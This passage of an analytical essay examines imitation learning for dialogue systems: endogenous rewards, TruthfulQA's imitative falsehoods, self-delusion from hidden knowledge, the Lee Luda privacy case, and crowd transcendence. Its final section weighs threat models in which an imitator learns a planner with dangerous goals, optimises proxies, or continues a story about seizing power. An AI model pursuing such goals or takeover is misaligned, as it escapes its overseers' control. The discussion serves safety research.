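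The result assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Language models meet the second condition. But people answer the same message in different ways, and experts whose choices vary are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues prove that when every token can add a point to the reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Even imitation methods that can ask the expert for more advice cannot avoid this in the worst case, although experts whose choices affect the reward less are easier to copy.

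### The gain in mathematics

To test the theory, Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, using a frozen copy of the same model to supply the reward. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, to 10.7 points on Minerva.

The reward contained no new information about mathematics, so the gain most likely came from what *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls sharpening, which means shifting a model towards replies that it already scores highly. Sharpening helps when those replies are also better and sampling rarely produces them. Li, Xu and colleagues used a KL penalty of only 0.01. With likelihood as the reward and $\alpha = 1$, the formula for the optimal policy raises the model's original probabilities to the power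 101, so a fully trained policy would almost always give the original model's most likely answer.

In the one example the researchers print, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a short solution. Reducing such rambling would raise scores whether or not the theory of human rewards is right. The experiment has no control to separate the two explanations, such as a different reward that also favours tidy answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists other rewards proposed for training without correct answers, including majority votes among the model's own answers and random numbers.

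The reward in the experiment also differed from that in the theorems. Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrank by 5% per token, reasoning that early tokens influence later ones. The first 50 tokens of a long answer therefore carried at least 92% of the weight, although answers could run to 1,024 tokens. With this discounting, the values $V$ no longer cancel, so the total reward depends on the part of the logits that training leaves undetermined.

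### The reward-model benchmark

RM-Bench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. The endogenous reward averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for Skywork-Reward, the best trained reward model in the comparison. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of a much larger trained model and a generative verifier, which scores a reply by the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the reply is good.

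| Scorer | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron Reward (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The result depends on the endogenous reward's large lead in chat, since Skywork-Reward did better in the other three categories. On the benchmark's hard pairs, the endogenous reward was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and Skywork-Reward was right 46.6% of the time.

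The scores are impressive for a method with no reward training of its own, but they came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained on preferences. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba first fine-tuned its Instruct models on more than a million examples, keeping only responses that every automatic scoring system rated flawless. It then trained them on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human and automated judgments of qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

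This training affects exactly what the endogenous reward measures. If reinforcement learning with reward $r_{\text{pref}}$ reaches its optimum, the formula from the first section gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{r_{\text{pref}}(x, y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

The trained model's log-probability then contains the preference reward as one of its terms. A high RM-Bench score could come from that term, so it does not show that imitating logs is enough.

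A fairer test would use a model trained only to predict human text. Qwen2.5 before this later training would be closer, but not ideal. Alibaba reduced the share of social media in its training data, increased the share of scientific and technical writing, and added synthetic text filtered with a reward model. Each of these steps made the frequency of different kinds of text in the data partly reflect a judgment about quality.

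### Fine-tuning as reward learning

The link between likelihood training and inverse reinforcement learning is older than the endogenous reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse soft-Q learning as next-token training with an extra term:

$$-\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\big(V(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

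The expression inside the square is the recovered reward for the token, where $\gamma$ discounts later value. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. A positive $\lambda$ penalises large rewards, which constrains the values that ordinary training leaves free.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between the recovered rewards and the quality of a model's own outputs. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. With ordinary training, the correlations for summarisation, translation and school mathematics were all between −0.05 and 0.04. Adding the extra term and mixing some of the model's own outputs into the training data raised them to 0.41 to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics.

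This is evidence against the idea that likelihood training alone produces a good reward model, but it is weaker than it appears. The correlations pooled outputs for different prompts, while the endogenous reward can be compared only between replies to the same prompt. The successful version also had information that a log lacks, since it could use the model's own outputs as examples of text to score lower than the demonstrations.

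*Beyond Imitation*, by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), proves the equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, with no discount and no extra penalty on the reward. They applied this result to four pre-trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 prompts with example responses, many written by other language models. They then trained it further with a reward taken from the fine-tuned version.

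The log-probability alone would favour short replies, so they subtracted the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s).$$

GPT-4o judged the results against the fine-tuned model on three sets of prompts. The table gives win rates for Arena-Hard, the most closely contested set, where 50% means no improvement.

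| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the halfway checkpoint | 62.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| With the value terms kept | 59.3% | 52.9% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| Log-probability alone | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 48.1% |

Under the exponential-choice assumption, the reward for a whole reply is its log-probability, but training on this reward made all four models worse. On the other two sets, log-probability did no better than 50.6%. The difference in log-probability between checkpoints from two stages of training did work as a reward, but the equivalence does not explain why. If both checkpoints had learned the human frequencies perfectly, this reward would be zero for every token. It measures what the model was still learning in the second half of fine-tuning, and the researchers describe it as incremental competence.

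The difference can still be informative. When Li, Vu and colleagues changed the overtime multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked pay calculation, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed much the same for most other tokens. They also found that every discount they tried, down to 0.93 per token, did worse than no discount. That range includes the discounts in *Generalist Reward Models*.

### The speaker's reward and the asker's need

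Even if the assumption holds exactly, the reward describes the preferences of the people who wrote the replies. In the laptop log, people send A, the sympathetic reply, nine times as often as C, the expert's advice. With $\alpha = 1$, A's reward is therefore higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This may accurately describe what strangers want from a casual exchange, since sympathy is quick to type and pleasant to give, but the person with the wet laptop needs C.

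The sender's reward for a reply also combines its usefulness to the reader with the effort of writing it. Suppose senders gain half a point for each point of usefulness. C is seven points more useful than A, so senders gain 3.5 points more from its usefulness. For C's total reward to be 2.2 points below A's, C must take 5.7 points more effort to write. If senders don't care about usefulness, an effort difference of 2.2 points explains the same log. Both explanations fit the frequencies equally well, so we can't use them to tell which is right. Many people also leave C unsaid because they don't know it, and the exponential rule counts their ignorance as a preference.

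Changing whose reply the model predicts can narrow the gap. If the context states that a repair technician is answering, a good predictor should give C a much higher probability. Li, Xu and colleagues found that the endogenous reward responds to such instructions. It matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time with a system prompt for an academic reader, compared with 30.4% with a prompt for entertainment. But these tests again used the Instruct model, whose training included hundreds of system prompts. The developer must also decide which speaker's preferences to use.

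*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof that logits are a Q-function but goes further, concluding that the resulting reward captures the logical consistency of the training data. The equations support this conclusion only if the people who wrote the data were choosing consistent text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the condition explicit by listing near-optimal expert demonstrations among the proof's assumptions.

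### Rational, anti-rational and habitual speakers

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, challenge the step from behaviour to reward more generally. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and at least three kinds of explanation fit it equally well:

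- The person is rational and has reward $R$.
- The person is anti-rational, always choosing what is worst by their own lights, and has reward $-R$.
- The person follows a fixed habit and has no reward at all.

The reversal also applies to exponential choice. Speakers who follow $\exp(r/\alpha)$ and speakers who follow $\exp(-r'/\alpha)$ with $r' = -r$ produce identical logs. On the first account A beats C by 2.2, on the second C beats A by 2.2, and on the third neither is better. More data from the same people cannot settle which account is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. Whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

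Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs to the program. A program for the habit needs little more than the behaviour itself, so it is close to the shortest that could fit. They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer, since it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

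This last step is a conjecture. In physics, a "law" could similarly just list everything that ever happens, yet scientists have not given up on simple laws. The reasonable account of a person might be the shortest program that generates their behaviour, however long that program is. Length would still not rule out the reversed reward, because its program is almost exactly as long. The choice between the two would not matter for prediction. But *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and a system that did so with the sign reversed would do the opposite of what they want.

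Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which define what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. One such assumption, exponential choice, rules out the anti-rational speaker, which few people would object to, but it also treats departures from the best choice as noise. Human errors are often systematic. In the laptop log, people recommend rice six times as often as they give the expert's advice. Under the exponential rule, this counts as a 1.8-point preference for rice, when it may be a false belief about rice.

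Researchers can instead model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a few steps ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. A dialogue system would similarly need to model what speakers know and how much effort they will spend, which message logs don't record.

Preference data offer another solution. If people who see A and C side by side prefer C, their choice contradicts the reward recovered from the log. Interpreting that choice still requires an assumption about how judges choose. The usual model is exponential choice between two options, and an anti-rational judge would pick the worse reply. But the assumption is more plausible here because the judge sees both replies, needs no expertise to come up with C, and can choose it as easily as A. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest using the endogenous reward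 to score every token and occasional human feedback to correct it. They warn that without such corrections, a model could reward itself for false statements that fit its training data.

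## What is lost when human replies are the target

Even a perfect predictor of human replies would be a poor guide to what a dialogue system should say, and more data or a larger model would mostly not help.

### Aims other than answering

People in conversation often want to be funny, win an argument, sell something or end the chat. The person who asked the question usually wants something else. If a share $w_k(x)$ of the people who reply in context $x$ have aim $k$, a perfect predictor learns the mixture

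$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x).$$

Suppose 30% of the replies to health questions on a forum are jokes. A system that samples from a model trained to predict those replies will joke with a frightened user three times in ten, unless the user's message contains a cue that made people on the forum more serious.

Fiction causes a similar problem. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. When they asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire in real life, it recommended inviting the vampire in and using a stake. People who write such things are usually telling stories, but a model trained on their text can repeat the stories as fact.

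*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) attributes the mismatch between model behavior and user expectations to how developers gather data. They usually don't collect large training sets to meet needs that users have defined in advance.

### Popular errors

Lin and colleagues were mainly interested in errors that people believe. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. When GPT-3 gives 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, it has failed to learn multiplication, and a model that predicts text better would get closer to the right answer, 152,643. But if many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a better model will repeat that claim more reliably.

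TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin et al. first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" passes. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

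The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. It gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

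Lin and colleagues selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which partly explains its low score. But they did not filter questions against GPT-Neo/J, and its larger versions also did worse than its smaller ones. They also changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question with the same form. Larger models did better on these, so awkward phrasing probably doesn't explain why they did worse on the originals.

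A second version of the test is directly relevant to imitation scorers. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each answer in a set of true and false ones, then measured the share of the total likelihood that went to the true answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models again did worse. Using these likelihoods to choose between the answers would have barely improved truthfulness.

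Models have since improved greatly. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published in 2025 by the benchmark's creators, pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer for each of 790 questions. It reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that even models trained only on next-token prediction seem to improve with size. One possible reason is that a better predictor can recognise contexts in which careful people would be answering. But these models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the progress.

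*KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) translated the new version into Filipino and tested seven chat models in both languages. The table shows results for five of them. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | English | Filipino |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.7% | 57.2% |

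The leading models have nearly solved the English test. Their large drops in Filipino may come from weaker command of the language or from truthfulness training that did not carry over to it, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

High scores on the paired version may also be partly due to the style of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature, since the correct response to a myth is often a denial.

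This is a problem for training a truthfulness scorer on such pairs. Namjoo and colleagues built nine classifiers on the internal representations of existing models and trained them on the full benchmark. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the stylistic features of a true one. Five of the nine did worse than chance. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, only two did worse than chance.

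### Mistakes that cost the same

Next-token training also treats serious and trivial mistakes alike. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. If a person wrote "The clinic opens at 9" and the model gave "9" a probability of one half, the loss is the same whether the other half went to "nine" or to "11".

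A perfect predictor would avoid this sort of mistake, but a real model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity for whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose a model has room to learn either a fact, which raises the probability of one token from 0.1 to 1, or a writer's style, which raises the probability of 20 tokens from 0.5 to 0.6. Learning the fact lowers the loss by 2.3 and learning the style lowers it by 3.6, so training favors the style, although the reader may care only about the fact.

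Stiennon and colleagues' other objection applies even to a model that predicts human text perfectly. The training objective rewards a model for giving probability to everything people wrote, including their poor work. The Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues studied end with a short summary by the poster. In one post, a man says he is about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which suggests that this is only his first date since the relationship ended, but the model is trained to predict it like any other summary.

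The researchers trained some models to copy the posters' summaries and others to produce summaries that human judges preferred. Judges chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences over the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a copying model ten times as large. The models trained on preferences wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. After controlling for length, the researchers found that judges still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

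The posters' summaries were evidently not hard to improve on. Judges gave the top overall rating to 23% of them, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to copy the posters, and 45% of those from the preference-trained model of the same size.

### Knowledge outside the log

A customer asks a shop about a refund, and the shop's agent checks the account and replies, "It went out on Tuesday." The log contains the reply but not the account. A predictor trained on many such exchanges learns that agents confidently name a day, so when it replaces the agent, it also names one, without having checked the account.

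Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the box opened. An observer who watches the expert can correctly infer the location from the choice:

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

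A model that has learned to predict these games but cannot see $\theta$ gives each box a probability of one half. If it chooses a box by sampling and then applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is there. The correct belief is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the model made the choice itself, without knowing $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion. In the same way, once the shop's dialogue system has written "Tuesday", it goes on as though the writer had seen the account.

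Mistaking its own choices for the expert's can make a copier more confident in a choice when the evidence should make it less confident. In another of the paper's examples, a game has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A copier that doesn't know which is best starts with a random pull. If that lever pays nothing, the probability that it is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. A copier that treats its own pull as the expert's instead raises the probability to 33%. This copier settled on a wrong lever in two of the paper's three sample runs. A copier that didn't treat its own choices as evidence was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three.

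More data of the same kind would not remove the bias, because the model already predicts the expert's behavior correctly. The effect is small when the missing information appears in the conversation, such as when a customer pastes in the refund record. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having an expert show what they would have done at each step. Logs cannot provide this because the people in them never responded to the model's choices. Ortega and colleagues also warn that retraining a model on its own text will confirm its delusions, which is a risk with logs of conversations between people and chatbots.

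This is one explanation for hallucination, in which a model confidently asserts things that are false or that it has no grounds for. Current chat models vary widely in how readily they admit ignorance. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, tests models on expert-level questions from several fields. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports the test's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In spring 2026, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

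These figures don't measure the effect of imitation, because all three models had a great deal of other training. A reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" would also encourage guessing.

### Who ends up in the log

A log contains only the replies that someone chose to write and nobody removed. Let $p(y \mid x)$ now stand for the replies people would give if everyone who read a message had to answer it, and let $s(x, y)$ be the probability that such a reply gets written and stays in the data. The predictor learns

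$$p_{\text{log}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, s(x, y).$$

The log reveals only the product, so a reply can be rare either because few people would give it or because it seldom survives.

Logged replies make people look better informed than they are, because people who don't know an answer are less likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 people read a question, of whom 900 have no idea and 100 think they know the answer. If 1% of those who have no idea reply, and half of those who think they know do, the log has 9 admissions of ignorance and 50 confident answers. A predictor trained on it will sound confident about 85% of the time, although only 10% of readers thought they knew. The log also has few examples of what to say when one doesn't know, which adds to the problem of hidden knowledge.

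Developers also filter the data. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, roughly 4%. They included only forums the general public could understand and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. These choices were sensible for their purpose, but a model trained on the result learns a typical summary length that the researchers set.

Removing bad material can also remove good responses to it. For instance, WildChat left out toxic conversations, and so also lost any useful examples in them of how to answer an abusive user.

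### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab built a chatbot called Lee Luda, or Iruda, from private messages. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and chatted with people on Facebook Messenger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, it had more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. In early January 2021, users complained that it used vulgar language and made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

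News reports about the complaints led the country's Personal Information Protection Commission to investigate. It found that Scatter Lab took its training data from two of its other apps, Textat and Science of Love, which had collected users' conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) reports that the company used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without their consent. According to Verdict, the data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and training data containing names and other personal details later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

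On 28 April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to correct them. It also imposed a penalty of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021) reports that the company used the conversations for Luda from February 2020 to January 2021. This was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminately processing personal information.

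The hateful remarks had drawn attention to the company, but the penalty was only for privacy violations in its use of the data. The contents of the log help explain both problems. People write private messages for one recipient who knows them, and no moderator reads the messages first. A remark between two friends has a different effect when a chatbot makes it to a stranger. Some users may also have provoked Luda's hateful remarks, and the published findings do not establish how many of them came from the log.

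Next-token training creates a privacy risk because it rewards a model for making all logged text more probable, including the real names and addresses people give in their replies. Companies can remove these details before training, but they have to find them among billions of informal messages.

### When a crowd beats its members

One might expect a system that copies people to be no more skilled than the people it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose $k$ experts all answer the same questions equally often. A perfect predictor learns the average of their answer distributions, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the average reward for a set of answers, then

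$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Sampling from the predictor therefore does no better than copying the best expert.

The limit no longer holds if the system favours its most probable answers. Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ below one sharpens the probabilities as the power distribution does, with a power of $1/\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the system always gives the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when the majority vote does.

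A chess experiment tested the idea by training separate models on Lichess games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, with no information about which moves were good. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that voting removes individual blunders.

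The third model did not surpass its players. The researchers suspect those players' moves were too alike, and they found less variety in common positions in that dataset. They also stress that the result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Taking the most common answer works only when people make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were random, so the right answer was usually still more common than any particular wrong one.

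People often share the same misconceptions. In the laptop example, advice to put the laptop in rice is six times as common as the expert's advice, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes it 36 times as likely. A good reply in conversation, unlike a good move in chess, can also be worded in many ways, so its probability is split among them, which again favours bland replies.

A mixture can also outperform the individuals it imitates without voting if people mostly speak about what they know. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions and 30% of legal ones correctly, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time over an equal mix of questions. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, a predictor that samples from their answers is right 84% of the time, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$. If they answer everything equally often, the predictor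 is right only 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the mixture can outperform both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be the one who answers it.

A third possibility is that a model combines facts when no single person knew all of them. One person might know which town a singer was born in, and another which country that town is in. To combine them, the model must learn how such facts fit together in general, so that it can answer questions that never came up in its training data.

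How much any of this helps a dialogue system depends on the log it imitates. A technical forum where specialists answer most questions comes much closer to these conditions than a general chat room.

### Choosing whom to copy

Logs contain much that a developer would struggle to write down. An instruction to be helpful and honest doesn't specify how much sympathy to offer before giving advice, or whether to answer "Can you talk?" with a yes or a worried question. People make these choices constantly, and a predictor can learn from millions of examples. Even the laptop log's most common reply, "Oh no, that sucks", would be a decent opening for the expert's instructions. Stiennon and colleagues also relied on imitation, starting their preference training from models that had learned to copy Reddit summaries.

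Developers can also choose better people to copy. If they keep the expert's advice in the laptop log at ten times the rate of other replies, its share rises from 5% to 34%, and the average usefulness of a sampled reply rises from 2.3 to 4.4. Lin and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning on examples chosen to demonstrate truthfulness. But someone has to decide which demonstrators are good, and the log does not contain that information. Choosing people who all think alike may also remove the variety that lets a crowd outperform its members.

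Better demonstrators do not solve the problem of hidden knowledge and can make it worse. In the two-box example, the expert never makes a mistake, which is why the copier is so confident. A developer can reduce the problem by asking demonstrators to reply using only the information the system will have. An agent who cannot see the customer's account would have to write, "I can't check that from here", and the system could safely copy that reply.

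## Imperfect copies and the safety case for imitation

Imitation appeals to people concerned about safety because it seems to rule out strange behaviour. Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat's main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world, for example, unless its user would. A dialogue system of this kind might be rude or mistaken, but only in ways that people already are.

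Christiano nevertheless considers the approach seriously flawed. A real system can't copy a person exactly, and an inexact copy comes with no such guarantee.

### A robot that copies only the failures

In Christiano's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly. Anyone would want it to stack them slowly, but it scores better on the usual measures of imitation if it fails every time.

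Suppose the robot fails with probability $f$ and otherwise stacks slowly. If the person and the robot each make one attempt, they do the same thing with probability $0.05f$, which is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails. The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human}) = f \ln\frac{f}{0.05} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{0}.$$

When $f = 1$, the second term disappears and the divergence is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For any smaller $f$ it is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. A discriminator also favours failure. Given equal numbers of attempts by the person and the robot, it can always identify a slow stacker, but it misclassifies 2.5% of attempts when the robot always fails.

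Reversing the divergence does not help. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{robot})$, the direction that next-token training minimises, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can't stack quickly. If the robot had a tiny, fixed chance of stacking quickly, the divergence would be finite, and it would minimise the divergence by failing the rest of the time.

### Confident guesses and empty hedges

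In conversation, a model more often lacks knowledge than speed, and when it lacks knowledge, the direction of the divergence matters a lot. Suppose a log contains many questions to a pharmacist about whether two medicines are safe to take together. The pharmacist correctly answers yes or no 85% of the time, says "I'd have to look that up" 10% of the time, and makes small talk the other 5%. A model has learned everything about these replies except the pharmacology. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions, and the model can't tell which half.

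The table shows the model's best policy under each direction, with $p$ for the pharmacist and $q$ for the model.

| Reply | Pharmacist | Lowest $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ | Lowest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 85% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Wrong answer | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| "I'd have to look that up" | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Small talk | 5% | 5% | 33% |

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, as next-token training does, makes the model copy the pharmacist's confident tone. It answers as often as the pharmacist but is wrong half the time. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ rules out anything the pharmacist would never say. Because any yes or no from the model would sometimes be wrong, this leaves only hedges and small talk.

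The second policy is harmless but useless, and a small change in the pharmacist's answers can make it harmful. If the pharmacist gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and the correct one 84% of the time, wrong answers are no longer ruled out, and the policy with the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is wrong 27% of the time.

When a model imitating a pharmacist doesn't know about a drug interaction, its most useful reply is something like "I don't know, but the leaflet in the box lists interactions." A pharmacist who knows the answer has no reason to send that, so the reply, like stacking blocks slowly, suits a less capable imitator but not the expert it copies.

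### The return of maximisation

Christiano suggests two remedies, both of which involve maximising something. The developer could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's goal and have the system pursue it, so that a slow stack counts as a success. Alternatively, a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, and the system could maximise that score. A sensible rater would prefer the slow stack to a collapsed pile, and an honest "I don't know" to a guess.

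However, the system now optimises a proxy again, and may find actions that score well for the wrong reasons. Christiano still considers maximisation a sensible response, and "the only one which we really understand at the moment". But he thinks direct imitation is worth trying to fix because it might avoid some of maximisation's problems.

Another of Christiano's suggestions addresses the opposite problem, a person who isn't good enough at the task. The system could imitate a person who has help from an existing AI system. This improves the demonstrations, but it doesn't help a system that already fails to match them.

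### Copying a planner

A separate dispute concerns systems that copy people very well. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them should acquire something like the planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, while the model infers a version with no time limit. A planner like that could have dangerous intermediate goals, even though every example it learned from was harmless. Krueger is uncertain how much this matters, because the errors may be harmless and developers might be able to restrict models to prevent planning.

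Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue the opposite in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one.

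They restate Krueger's worry as the claim that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would", so the model will learn the former. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and a model that predicted ordinary human behaviour almost everywhere but perfect optimisation in a few special contexts would be cumbersome. They also argue that all human actions, even very careful work, are easy to tell apart from optimisation in the dangerous sense, which would include seizing the world's resources just to be sure of success.

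This reply is strongest when the log contains evidence that distinguishes the two descriptions. A person who plans ten years ahead and one who plans without limit may write identical messages to a customer, so a support log provides little evidence for the right description. The safety case then depends largely on what the model does in situations unlike any in its data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could start planning for itself. Cohen and Hutter respond that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and that it outputs only a plan. If the model works out which emails someone would send to manufacture computers, no computers get made unless something sends the emails.

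The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Conversation logs contain plenty of fiction, so this could happen in a dialogue system. Cohen and Hutter answer that a good imitator would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the story would not contain a plan that works.

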